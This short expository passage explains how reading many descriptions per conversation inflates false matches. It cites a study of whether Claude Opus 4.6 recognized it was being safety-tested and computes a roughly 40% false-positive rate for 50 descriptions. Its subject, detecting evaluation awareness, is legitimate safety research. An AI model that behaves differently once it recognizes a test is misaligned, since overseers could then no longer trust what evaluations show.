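Reading many descriptions for each conversation brings back the screening problem, because each description is another chance for a false match. In a study of whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized safety tests, the researchers flagged a conversation if any of 50 descriptions referred to being tested. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests. But if each description had an independent 1% chance of wrongly naming Siemens, about 40% of conversations would have at least one false mention among their 50 descriptions.
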